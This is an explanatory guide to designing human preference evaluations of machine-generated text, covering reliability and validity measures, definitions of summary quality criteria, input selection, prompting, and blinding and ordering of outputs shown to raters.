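# Designing human preference evaluations of generated text

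## What a preference evaluation consists of

In a human preference evaluation, people read texts that several computer systems generated for the same purpose and say which they like best. Researchers and companies use these studies to compare summarizers, translation programs, chatbots and other software that generates text. There is no standard way to run one. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) found that researchers' methods varied widely. Some of these differences can change which system wins.

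Preference evaluations all have much the same parts. The systems are the models being compared, each with its own prompt and settings. Every system gets the same inputs, such as a hundred news articles, and writes one output for each, such as a summary. Human raters read the outputs and answer a question about them, such as "Which summary do you prefer?" Depending on the answer format, they pick the best output, pick the best and the worst (best-worst scaling), pick the better of two, or score each output on a scale. A scoring rule then turns the replies into one number per system, often the share of inputs on which it won. The evaluation ends with a claim, for instance that readers prefer system A to system B.

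In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of two decades of criticism of evaluation methods, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) describe a pipeline in which an error at any step affects the final number, but readers can't detect it there. They also distinguish between picking the best of the available systems and finding out how good that system is. Preferences only show which system is best, since people can prefer one of three summaries of an article even when all three are bad.

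Automatic scores cost far less than human raters, but most of them measure how closely an output resembles a human-written text for the same input, and two good summaries of one article can have few words in common. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) compared four automatic methods with people's choices between summarizers. The methods agreed with people on the winner in 44% to 78% of comparisons, while random guessing would give 50%.

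### One study from start to finish

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compares a general-purpose language model with models trained on large collections of summaries. The three systems were OpenAI's GPT-3, which received only a description of the task; BRIO, which was trained specifically on news summaries; and T0, which was trained to follow written instructions for many language tasks. The study's design is still a good example of a preference evaluation, although newer models have replaced all three systems and their scores don't show what a current model can do.

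The researchers used two separate sets of articles, 100 from CNN and 100 from the BBC. For each set, they recruited 60 raters and gave each rater five articles, so three raters judged each article. For each article, raters marked the summary they liked most and the one they liked least, and wrote down their reasons. They could mark several summaries if they saw no difference. The instructions mentioned focus and factual correctness as examples of what might matter in a summary but did not define a good one, so each rater applied their own standard.

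The researchers counted the votes article by article. On the CNN set, GPT-3 won the vote on 58% of articles, BRIO on 36% and T0 on 8%. The shares total more than 100% because a vote could end in a tie. The individual votes were less one-sided. All three raters chose GPT-3 on fewer than 30% of the articles, so in about half of its wins at least one rater had not voted for it.

The paper claims that people overwhelmingly prefer the GPT-3 summaries. A sceptic could object that 60 other raters, reading 100 other articles, might have produced a different ranking. Even if the ranking is repeatable, the sceptic could object that raters' preferences may have little to do with which summaries are better.

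### Reliability and validity

The sceptic's doubts correspond to two terms from psychological testing, reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it would give the same answer, and valid if it measures what the researchers say it measures. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the standard relation between the two, in which high validity requires high reliability but high reliability does not guarantee validity.

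*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to the evaluation of generated text, distinguishes random from systematic errors. Random errors, such as those caused by tiredness, a passing mood or a slip of the mouse, cancel out as judgements accumulate, but systematic errors remain. If raters favour longer texts regardless of content, recruiting ten times as many raters makes the result more precise without removing the bias towards length.

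Reliability is much the easier of the two to quantify. Researchers commonly report one of two statistics, which can differ widely for the same data.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha, which carries the name of the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, measures agreement on single texts. It sets the disagreement that occurred against the disagreement one would expect if someone had shuffled the same answers at random among the texts:

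α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two raters, Meg and Owen, each mark ten items 0 or 1. In a preference evaluation, 1 could mean "this summary is good". Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten items, so their observed disagreement is 0.4. Of their twenty marks, fourteen are 0 and six are 1, so two marks drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. It is much lower than the 60% raw agreement because most of that agreement came from both raters usually answering 0.

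On a rating scale, 4 against 5 is a milder disagreement than 1 against 5, and alpha can reflect this by weighting each mismatch by the square of the difference. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four raters and values from 1 to 5, alpha for the same data is 0.743 when every mismatch counts in full and 0.849 with squared differences. An alpha reported without its weighting is therefore hard to interpret.

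*IAA III* (2025), a set of university lecture slides on agreement between annotators, uses a threshold of 0.67 for alpha. In its example, three people label four texts as positive or negative. They are unanimous on two and split two to one on the others. The resulting alpha of 0.389 is below the threshold, so the labels are too unreliable for the task. Agreement in evaluations of generated text is usually below what most scales count as acceptable, according to *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey. Low agreement is less damaging in most preference studies because their purpose is to rank a handful of systems rather than to label every text correctly.

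### Split-half reliability

A ranking is reliable if a second study would put the systems in the same order. Split-half reliability estimates this by splitting one study into two smaller ones. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) randomly divide the judgements into two groups that share neither raters nor documents, compute each system's average score in each group, and correlate the two sets of scores. They do this for 1,000 random splits and report the average correlation.

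Suppose that one such split of a study with four systems gives these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| System | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| D | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The correlation between the columns is 0.96, even though B and C have changed places. It is high because A is well ahead and D far behind in both halves, and with so few systems these extremes largely determine the correlation. A rank correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.8. A high split-half reliability is therefore good evidence for the broad order of the systems but weak evidence for any narrow lead.

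Researchers split their data in different ways. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021), which asked people to judge how close pairs of sentences are in meaning, puts the same pairs in both halves and divides only the judgements. Its split-half reliability of 0.84 therefore estimates how closely the scores would match those from another round of judgements on the same pairs. Steen and Markert's split is stricter because the halves differ in both documents and raters.

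*Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (2017) notes that each half contains only half the judgements, so the correlation, r, describes a study of half the size. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction, estimates the reliability of the full study as 2r/(1 + r), which turns 0.84 into 0.91. Both halves use the same recruitment and question wording, so a high figure, corrected or not, is no evidence that other kinds of people, or a different question, would produce the same ranking.

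### How raters can disagree while the ranking holds

Alpha can be low even when split-half reliability is high. If every rater has a 60% chance of preferring system A to system B on every article, two raters of the same article agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). This is the rate expected by chance when 60% of all answers are A, so alpha is 0. But over 300 judgements, A gets about 180 votes, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 if the judgements are independent. A would then come out ahead in more than 999 of 1,000 repeats.

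Steen and Markert found the same pattern in real data. They had people judge summaries of 100 news articles for coherence and for repetition, either by rating each summary from 1 to 7 or by ranking all the summaries of an article. Across the four experiments, alpha ran from 0.18 to 0.43 and split-half reliability from 0.91 to 0.98. The contrast was most striking for the coherence ratings, which had an alpha of 0.22 and a split-half reliability of 0.96. Both figures were lowest when raters ranked summaries by repetition. Most summaries had no repetition and raters could not give ties, so their rankings were probably often arbitrary.

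Each of these experiments happened to be the same size as one of Goyal and colleagues' article sets, with 60 raters, five articles per rater and three raters per article. The question was different, so the reliability figures do not carry over directly. Still, they suggest that, with gaps as wide as 58%, 36% and 8%, raters' disagreement about GPT-3 is a poor reason to doubt that it would win again.

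Two papers from 2026 report similar splits. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, five raters scored explanations of why a claim was true or false. Alpha was 0.36 for how misleading an explanation was and between 0.10 and 0.13 for the other three criteria, but the raters put the competing methods in a reasonably stable order. The sample was only 30 claims, which is weak evidence for any ordering. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, three people marked errors in texts that models had written from structured data. Alpha was 0.37 on which words were wrong, but agreement was high once the researchers compared whole systems. Agreement also depended on the type of error, and was close to zero for passages that were misleading without being false.

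Alpha depends on the systems in the study as well as on the raters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long answers to research questions, found lower agreement among experts when the compared systems were close in quality. When the researchers kept only a strong, a middling and a weak system, agreement rose substantially, although the raters and their judgements had not changed. Adding a very poor system to a comparison can therefore raise alpha, and alphas from two studies with different systems do not show which had the more careful raters. A low value may mean that the task was unclear or that the texts were similar in quality. In the second case the disagreement is useful, because if raters divide evenly between two summaries, the two are probably about equally good.

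Averaging ratings removes only random disagreement. When raters fall into camps, say one that wants brevity and one that wants detail, the average depends on how many of each the researchers happened to recruit. *STABLEVAL* (2026) proposes repeatedly ranking the systems with random subsets of the raters and checking how far the ranking stays the same, which would help expose this problem.

### Stable answers to the wrong question

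SummEval, a public collection of rated summaries from 2021, shows how much reliability and validity can differ. It contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for 100 articles. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) each rated every summary from 1 to 5. Narayanan (2026) reexamined the individual ratings in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*. The crowdworkers were consistent with each other. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, and the crowdworker panel's alpha was about 0.49, higher than in any of Steen and Markert's experiments.

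Yet the crowdworkers' ratings were useless for comparing systems. The system that wrote a summary accounted for about 1% of the variation in their scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The two panels' average scores were almost uncorrelated (0.01 to 0.07). The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, but Narayanan could not establish what they were responding to. The data do not prove the experts right either, because the experts saw each other's scores before a second round of rating, which by itself pushes ratings together.

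A panel with an alpha of 0.49 could not tell the systems apart, while one with an alpha of 0.22 ranked them almost identically in both halves of the data. A split-half test on system scores would probably have revealed SummEval's problem if the halves contained different articles. If both halves contained the same articles, the crowdworkers' shared reactions to particular summaries would have appeared in each half and looked like a difference between systems.

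A ranking of systems can be stable and still change when raters are asked a different question. Shaib and colleagues asked three raters to rank three models' summaries of 100 news articles. When asked which summary they preferred, the raters chose OpenAI's GPT-4 over StableLM, an openly available model, on 79% of articles. The winner stayed the same in all 1,000 random subsets of 50 articles, although the same three people had judged every article. But when asked which summary best captured the main details of the event, the raters favored StableLM (on 69% of articles in the paper's chart, 76% in its text). Someone who relied on the general preference to choose a summarizer for capturing main details would have picked the wrong model.

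Goyal and colleagues asked only the general question. This was reasonable for a claim about what readers like, because a definition would have replaced the readers' standards with the researchers' own. However, a vote for GPT-3 from someone who enjoyed the style counts the same as a vote from someone who checked the facts. The raters' written reasons give some indication of what they had in mind.

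Another way to test validity is to check whether other measures of the same quality agree. In this case, the raters' preferences conflicted with scores from ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. This is probably more a reason to doubt ROUGE than the raters, since Gehrmann and colleagues cite several studies in which ROUGE scores barely correlated with human judgements of summaries. Even so, the vote is evidence only of general preference. To claim that GPT-3's summaries were more accurate or more relevant, the researchers would have had to ask about accuracy or relevance separately and define the term for the raters.

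## Defining relevance, fluency, factual accuracy and coverage

To show more than which text raters prefer overall, researchers need criteria, the qualities that raters judge one at a time. For summaries, these are usually relevance, fluency, factual accuracy and coverage, or similar qualities. Researchers have used the same word for very different qualities, even though the words seem self-explanatory.

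### One name, several meanings

"Relevance" has had at least three meanings. *NEWSROOM* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) measured it by asking, "Are the details provided by the summary consistent with details in the article?", which is a question about factual accuracy. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) defined it as the selection of important content, and told raters to penalise repetition and excess information. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (Wallace, Saha and colleagues, 2020), it meant staying on topic. Doctors judged the relevance of automatic summaries of medical trials from the summary and the title of the review alone.

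The same summary can score high under one of these meanings of relevance and low under another. Suppose an article reports that a city council has voted to close a bridge for six months of repairs, and also mentions that the bridge is green and dates from 1931. A summary that gives only the color and the date is relevant in Grusky and colleagues' sense, because both details are in the article. It is also more or less on topic, as Wallace and colleagues required. But it has almost no relevance by Fabbri and colleagues' definition, because it leaves out everything important.

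*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examines how common such differences are in 165 papers with human evaluations, published between 2000 and 2019 at the main conferences on text generation. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 names. Grouping the evaluations by what raters had actually judged left 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" varied most, with 15 different meanings, including grammaticality, readability and how human the text sounded.

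Readers of these papers often could not tell which meaning applied. The papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations, and for 311 they did not give the question raters answered. Fifty of the questions they did give mixed several criteria, as in "how grammatical and readable is this text?" A rater who finds a text grammatical but hard to read has no good answer, and two raters with the same opinion of the text may give different scores because they weigh the two qualities differently.

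The figure of 71 is approximate, because in trials on sets of ten papers, Howcroft and colleagues often disagreed about which of their own standard criteria a paper had used, with an alpha of 0.25 at best. They put this down partly to how little information the papers contained. But *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), a survey of another field, supports their main point. It found that nearly half of the evaluations labelled "fluency" were about grammaticality or naturalness.

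### Attempts at a standard list

An obvious remedy is a shared list of criteria. *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) took an early step with a system for classifying evaluations to show which are comparable. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record the details of an evaluation, builds on the same ideas. Its most useful distinction is between judging an output in its own right, against the input, and against something external. This determines what raters must see. They can judge fluency from the output alone, but they need the input to judge coverage.

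Belz and other researchers later published QCET, a taxonomy of 111 criteria. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used it in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* to sort the criteria from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025, and had to add six more. In human evaluations of summaries, omissions and factual truth were increasingly used as criteria, while fluency and informativeness were used less. However, language models sorted each criterion from its name, without its definition. Since the same name can have many meanings, the trend is more reliable evidence of which words researchers use than of what they measure.

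A list of more than 100 criteria helps researchers describe a study, but raters can handle only a few, and the definitions of those few should overlap as little as possible.

### Relevance and coverage

Relevance is how far a summary keeps to what matters for its stated purpose. Coverage is how much of the important content of the source appears in the summary. The two are easy to confuse because both depend on what is important, but relevance is a share of the summary and coverage is a share of the source:

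relevance = important statements in the summary / all statements in the summary

coverage = important points that the summary conveys / all important points in the source

Suppose the article about the bridge makes ten important points, and a summary has six statements, five of which each convey a different important point. The summary's relevance is 5/6, or 83%, and its coverage is 5/10, or 50%. Raters usually give an overall impression instead of counting, but the instructions should still specify which of the two proportions to estimate.

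*Policies and Evaluation for Online Meeting Summarization* (Schneider, Turchi and Waibel, 2025) defines two criteria that overlap. Raters scored meeting summaries for "adequacy", which included covering all the major topics, and for "relevance", the extent to which a summary captured the important content and not useless parts. A summary that leaves out half of the important topics does badly on both. The average scores for adequacy and relevance differed by at most 0.4 on a five-point scale for each of the six systems, and were identical for two of them. The systems may have been about equally good at both, but the overlap makes it hard to tell.

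To judge relevance, raters need the summary and a description of who will read it and why. If the summary is meant to convey an article's main points, they also need the article. A suitable question is "How much of this summary would be useful to that reader?" Background information is a borderline case, but raters can count it as relevant if it helps the reader understand a main point. For example, the number of vehicles that cross the bridge each day is not part of the council's decision, but it helps the reader see why the closure matters.

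Raters always need the source to judge coverage. Grusky and colleagues have a good question for this criterion, which they call informativeness: "How well does the summary capture the key points of the article?" Coverage is harder to judge when a main point contains a mistake, such as when a summary says the bridge will close but gives the wrong month. If raters mark the point as missing and also mark an error under factual accuracy, they penalize the system twice for one mistake. It is simpler to count the point as covered if the reader would still learn it, and to mark the wrong month only under factual accuracy.

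### Factual accuracy

Factual accuracy means that the statements in a summary are correct according to a stated standard. Often the standard is the source document alone. The criterion is then called faithfulness, and a true statement that the source doesn't support counts as an error. Wallace and colleagues instead used the conclusions that human experts had written after reviewing the same trials. Raters need to have the standard in front of them along with the summary.

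Questions about factual accuracy need careful wording. Shaib and colleagues asked raters whether any of the summaries contained factual errors, which they explained as phrases that do not appear in the article. Taken literally, that makes every paraphrase an error. Agreement between pairs of raters varied, with kappa (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) ranging from 0.13 to 0.52. The researchers suggest that raters may have differed in their tolerance of small errors or found the task mentally demanding. The ambiguous explanation may also have contributed. A safer question is "Does the article support everything in this summary, even if the wording is different?"

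Omissions are the main difficulty in separating factual accuracy from coverage. In some of the medical reviews, the experts had concluded that there was no reliable evidence for a treatment, but had cautiously hinted at a possible benefit. Some automatic summaries reported only the lack of evidence. Everything in such a summary is correct, but a doctor who reads it doesn't learn of the possible benefit. Wallace and colleagues had not told their two doctors how to score these omissions, which became the most common reason for disagreement. On one set of ten reviews, the doctors' scores for factual accuracy had a kappa of only 0.04, and one doctor's scores averaged 1.62 points higher than the other's on a five-point scale.

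The simplest rule is to judge factual accuracy only on what the summary says and to mark omissions under coverage. But a summary can mislead through what it leaves out, so for medical texts researchers may prefer to count a misleading omission as an inaccuracy. Under either rule, the two doctors would have applied the same definition of accuracy.

### Fluency

Fluency is how well a summary reads as language, whatever its content, so raters need only the summary to judge it. Grusky and colleagues asked, "Are the individual sentences of the summary well-written and grammatical?" Like Fabbri and colleagues, they restricted fluency to single sentences and had a separate criterion, coherence, for how well the sentences fit together. Researchers who don't have a coherence criterion can include the links between sentences under fluency, as long as they mention this in the instructions.

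Repetition could fall under more than one criterion. One summary that Fabbri and colleagues collected describes an incident as "caught on camera camera camera". Their experts gave it 1.7 out of 5 for fluency and 5 for consistency with the article. The crowdworkers gave it 2.8 for fluency and only 3.2 for consistency, apparently because they took the repetition for a factual problem. Instructions can settle this by telling annotators to count accidentally repeated words against fluency, and points made twice in different words against relevance.

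### How detailed a definition should be

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) is about language models as evaluators, but it includes useful examples of how to define grammaticality at several levels of detail. The shortest definition is whether the text is grammatical. A fuller one adds that raters should disregard content and meaning, another gives examples of errors, such as misspellings and wrong tenses, and another describes what each score from 1 to 5 means.

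The instruction to disregard content is probably the most valuable of these additions for human raters, because it separates the criterion from the others. Examples help with cases that raters would otherwise have to decide for themselves. A longer definition is not always clearer, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives raters a full paragraph on "non-redundancy" in machine-written explanations. The paragraph covers repetition and irrelevant information, but also says that the explanation should agree with common sense. A low score could therefore mean that an explanation was repetitive, irrelevant or contrary to common sense.

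### When the question changes the winner

Shaib and colleagues tested how much the choice of question matters. They compared summaries by GPT-4, StableLM and Google's FlanT5 of 100 articles from each of three news collections. Through the freelancing website Upwork, they hired seven professional proofreaders, three for each of two collections and one for the third. They paid each proofreader $325 to read 100 articles and rank three summaries of each, which took 10 to 13 hours.

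The proofreaders ranked the summaries under four questions:

1. Which summaries did they prefer overall?
2. Which would they prefer if they were monitoring the news for important world events?
3. Which best captured the main details of the event?
4. Which had the fewest unnecessary details?

On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which system raters preferred depended on the question in two of the three comparisons. StableLM beat GPT-4 in 21% of cases overall but in 76% on main details. It beat FlanT5 in 54% of cases overall but in only 47% when raters imagined that they were monitoring world events. GPT-4 stayed ahead of FlanT5 on every question.

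The reversal from 21% to 76% is far too large to be explained by which articles the researchers happened to pick, but the one from 54% to 47% could easily be. With 100 articles, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 5 percentage points, so neither 54% nor 47% shows a clear preference for either system.

The layout of the task also affects how to interpret the larger reversal. Raters ranked the three summaries on one page and saw the article only on the next page, with the question about factual errors. Because they had not yet read the article when they chose the summary that best captured the main details, they could only judge which one seemed to contain them. This may have favoured longer or more specific summaries. The result is strong evidence that the choice of question can change which model wins, but much weaker evidence that StableLM covered the articles better than GPT-4.

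In other studies, the question changes the strength of raters' overall preference without reversing it. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had people compare scientific texts with versions revised by a language model. They tended to prefer the revised versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but less strongly for authenticity. Some raters clearly favoured the human originals on authenticity and trustworthiness, while others strongly preferred the revised texts.

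### Conflicts between criteria

Improving a summary on one criterion can make it worse on another. If someone adds four statements to the six-statement summary of the bridge article, and two of them convey new important points, coverage rises from 50% to 70% while relevance falls from 83% to 70%. Whether the longer summary is better depends on the reader. A journalist who will not read the article might prefer it, while a commuter with a minute to spare might not.

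Two of Shaib and colleagues' questions conflict, since a summary with more of the main details will often have more unnecessary ones too. Researchers can reduce this conflict, but not remove it, by giving all systems the same length limit. They should decide before the study which quality matters more for the intended use. Otherwise they may be tempted to emphasise whichever one their own system did better on.

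### Leakage between criteria

Scores on two criteria can also correlate because raters fail to judge the criteria separately. For example, raters may score a summary higher for accuracy because they enjoy its style, which should affect only its fluency score. Fabbri and colleagues' crowdworkers gave similar scores on all four criteria, even to summaries that experts scored very differently from one criterion to the next. The researchers suspect that the crowdworkers' overall impression of each summary influenced every score.

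Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, measured leakage in model judges, which are language models that score texts in place of human raters. They used texts that people had already scored on several criteria. To test relevance, for example, they separated texts whose relevance score was close to their other scores from texts whose relevance score was very different, such as a relevant but clumsy summary. If fluency influences a judge's relevance scores, the judge will make more mistakes on relevant but clumsy summaries than on summaries that are good or bad on every criterion. The difference in accuracy between the two groups indicates how much leakage there is.

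Ten models judged texts that included news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews. All of them showed significant leakage on at least some criteria, meaning that other criteria influenced the score. For example, one model that was supposed to score relevance criticized a summary for being disjointed and lacking a clear narrative flow. Telling three of the models not to let other criteria influence the score hardly changed the average amount of leakage. Breaking a summary into small facts and checking each one against the source worked better, and left no significant leakage in the scores for factual accuracy.

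Li and Chaturvedi think the human raters were less affected, because they agreed with each other about equally well on both groups of texts. This is weak evidence, because raters will still agree if good prose raises all their relevance scores by a similar amount. Fabbri and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, agreed moderately well with each other even though they barely distinguished the criteria.

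An instruction to judge each quality separately is easy to add and worth including, but the results for models are a reason not to rely on it. The order of the task gives researchers more control. Wallace and colleagues first showed doctors the summary alone and had them judge whether it was on topic and made sense. The experts' conclusions and the questions about factual accuracy came on a second page, so an error that a doctor found there couldn't lower the score for fluency. A pleasant style can still raise the score for accuracy, which is one reason to have raters check individual facts.

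### One overall question or four separate ones

A single question about overall preference takes raters less time than rating each quality separately, and their answers can reflect qualities the researchers did not think of. It also lets each rater decide how much accuracy matters compared with style, as ordinary readers do. However, the answers don't show why raters preferred one text to another.

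Separate questions provide this information, but someone then has to decide how to combine the answers. Even a plain average is a choice, because it gives every criterion the same weight. In Schneider and colleagues' study of meeting summaries, a system based on GPT-4 averaged 4.2 and one based on an older model, BART, averaged 4.1. The GPT-4 system scored higher on fluency (4.3 to 3.8) but lower on adequacy (3.9 to 4.2). If these small differences are real, someone who needs a complete record of a meeting should choose the BART system, despite its lower average.

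When the budget allows, it is best to ask raters both to score each criterion and to give an overall preference, and to report the answers separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this, with ratings on three criteria and a ranking by overall quality. The overall question should come first, because raters who have just scored four criteria will probably base their preference on those four. If one system scores higher on the criteria but raters prefer another overall, they either weigh the criteria unequally or care about something outside the list. Asking raters to write down their reasons can help show which.

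Evaluators need to define quality to make a claim about accuracy, but not to make one about what readers like, such as Goyal and colleagues' claim about GPT-3. Definitions usually make scores easier to interpret, but they can hide real differences between readers. In the 2026 study of scientific writing, a strict definition of authenticity might have produced more agreement, but it would have concealed that only some readers find a model's revisions less authentic.

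### When nearly all outputs are fluent

Fluency often fails to separate systems because almost every output scores well. This was already true of many summarizers in 2020. In Fabbri and colleagues' study, experts gave thirteen systems average scores of 4.74 to 4.94 out of 5 for fluency, but 3.20 to 4.18 for coherence. Wallace and colleagues compared five systems on 100 medical reviews, and one doctor rated the fluency of 88 to 97 of each system's summaries as good or very good. Only 34 to 54 of each system's summaries agreed at least moderately with the experts' conclusions.

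When nearly all outputs get the top fluency score, counting fluency as a quarter of the total adds almost the same number to every system and makes their totals look more alike. The raters' time is then better spent on accuracy and coverage. If a small pilot shows this pattern, researchers can replace the fluency scale with a box that raters tick if they notice a language fault. Shaib and colleagues used a similar question, which covered grammar, formatting and unusual symbols. Their raters did not agree well on it (kappa was between −0.08 and 0.54), so the instructions should include examples of faults.

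Dropping fluency without checking it first is risky, because a poor system can be hard to spot in advance. Two systems in Fabbri and colleagues' study scored below 4 on fluency, while most of the others scored close to 5. Researchers interested in style can ask a more demanding question, such as which text is clearer to the intended reader. In the study of scientific writing, raters had preferences about clarity even though competent writers had produced the originals.

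Scores on other criteria can reach the same ceiling if the definitions are too easy to satisfy. The doctor in Wallace and colleagues' study gave the top relevance score to between 93 and 98 of each system's 100 summaries, because a summary only had to be strongly on topic. A definition that also penalised unimportant detail would have left more room for the systems' scores to differ.

### An instruction sheet for raters

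This version is for summaries of news articles, with factual accuracy checked against the article. It works for scoring summaries as well as for choosing between them.

> You will judge summaries of a news article, written for people who have not read it and want to know its main points. Judge each quality separately, because a summary can be good in one way and bad in another. Before you read the article, read the summaries and judge their **fluency**, which is how well they read. Look for grammar mistakes, words repeated by accident and sentences that do not fit together, and ignore whether the content is true or important. Then read the article, note its main points and judge the other three qualities. **Factual accuracy** is whether the article supports everything in the summary. Different wording is fine if the meaning is the same, but count any unsupported statement as an error, even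 if you know it is true. Ignore anything the summary leaves out. **Coverage** is how many of the main points a reader would learn from the summary. Count a point even if a small detail is wrong, but not if the mention is too vague for the reader to learn it. Ignore extra information. **Relevance** is how much of the summary is about the main points. Background is fine if it helps the reader understand one of them. Mark the summary down for minor details and repeated points, but ignore main points that are missing.

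## Selecting the texts and showing them to raters

After defining the criteria, researchers choose the inputs, collect an output from each system and decide how to show the outputs to raters. Any of these choices can favour one system. Raters also respond to features that have little to do with the criterion, such as how long a text is or how confident it sounds.

### Choosing the inputs

The inputs should resemble those the systems will receive in use. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues point out in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) that standard test collections differ from what people ask chatbots to do, and that people phrase the same request in many ways. For a news summarizer, a random sample of the articles its users read is better than a set researchers picked because it looked suitable.

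The mix of inputs can affect which system wins. The data company Scale AI runs a chat application that sometimes shows users two answers to their latest message and asks which they prefer. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) compares versions of Anthropic's Claude that reason at length before answering with versions that don't. The reasoning versions did better on hard questions, but most users asked easier ones, so reasoning gave no consistent advantage overall. This result is fair for everyday chat but could mislead someone who needs a model for difficult research.

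Inputs should also vary in difficulty. Elangovan and colleagues warn that if a test is very easy or very hard, all the systems get similar scores, which hides real differences. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a ranking in November 2025 for expert-level questions, which are only 5.5% of the total but separate the models more sharply.

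A sample with extra hard inputs no longer represents ordinary use, but researchers can correct for this by weighting the results. Suppose 80% of the articles a summarizer handles are short reports and 20% are long investigations, and researchers sample 50 of each. If system A wins on 50% of the short reports and 70% of the investigations, its unweighted win rate is 60%. Weighting each type of article by its share of actual use lowers the win rate to 54%.

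Articles should also be recent. Developers rarely document their training data in detail, and a model may have been trained on an old article together with its published summary. Its output would then be weak evidence of how it handles new articles. It is safest to use articles published after the release of the newest system in the study. The number of articles needed depends mainly on how close the systems are in quality.

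### Prompting the systems

The simplest fair procedure is to send every system the same prompt, but a given wording may suit one model better than another. Researchers can instead adapt the prompt to each system, as long as they put the same effort into each and develop the prompts on inputs outside the study. This shows how the systems compare when someone has tried to get good results from each, rather than how they compare on one prompt. Either way, researchers should settle the prompts before any rater votes and use each system's first output for every input. Picking the best of several attempts for only one system would give it an unfair advantage.

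Small technical settings can also affect rankings. Scale AI used the raw output of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which often lacked the codes that Scale AI's application turns into headings and lists. Both models tended to rank lower, and Scale AI suspects that plain formatting was part of the reason. Users might rank the same models higher in an application that formats their answers.

Researchers should also check that they are testing the version of a model that their readers can use. In April 2025, LMArena ranked a version of Meta's Llama 4 that differed from the one Meta had released publicly. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena described the ranked version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site then added the public version and changed its policies.

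Conversations pose a further problem because each answer depends on the earlier ones. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that two of Google's Gemini models did better in later turns when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model. All systems should therefore continue from the same conversation history, and no single company's models should have written most of the histories.

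### How many outputs to show together

Raters can see differences more easily when outputs are side by side, but every extra output gives them more to read and remember. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five outputs for each input. Earlier research had found that raters agreed best when they saw several outputs together, but Hosking and colleagues expected five full texts to be too demanding, so they showed two at a time and paired each output once with each of the other four.

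Three or four short news summaries usually fit on one page, but two is safer for long answers. When raters see only some of the outputs together, each system should appear equally often with each of the others. Otherwise, a mediocre system could look good because it usually appeared next to a bad one.

### Hiding names and randomizing order

Raters should not know which system wrote which output, since a famous name could influence them. Scale AI reveals the names only after the vote. Even with neutral labels, if "Summary A" always comes from the same system, raters may form an opinion of A and carry it from one article to the next. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the summaries separately for each medical review. An output can also reveal which system wrote it, for example when a chatbot names the company that made it. Arena filters out votes in which this happens.

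The order in which two summaries are shown affects votes even when the systems' names are hidden. Suppose that 20% of votes go to whichever summary is on the left, and that 70% of the remaining votes go to system A. If A is always on the left, it gets 76% of all votes. If it is always on the right, it gets 56%. With random order it gets about 66%, which is still below 70% but no longer depends on which side the researchers chose for it. Showing each pair equally often in both orders works slightly better than random order, which can put A on one side more often by chance.

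Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, showed crowdworkers every pair of answers in both orders. They report in their analysis that crowdworkers clearly preferred the first answer and experts the second, although their introduction calls the crowdworkers almost unbiased. In May 2026, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left in one new type of comparison, and began correcting for it statistically. Because the direction of the effect can vary, balancing the order is better than assuming a particular bias and subtracting it.

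### When to show the source document

Raters should judge fluency before they see the source document, because someone who has just read an article can fill gaps in its summary without noticing. If the summary mentions "the minister" without saying which one, a rater who knows the article will understand, but the intended reader won't.

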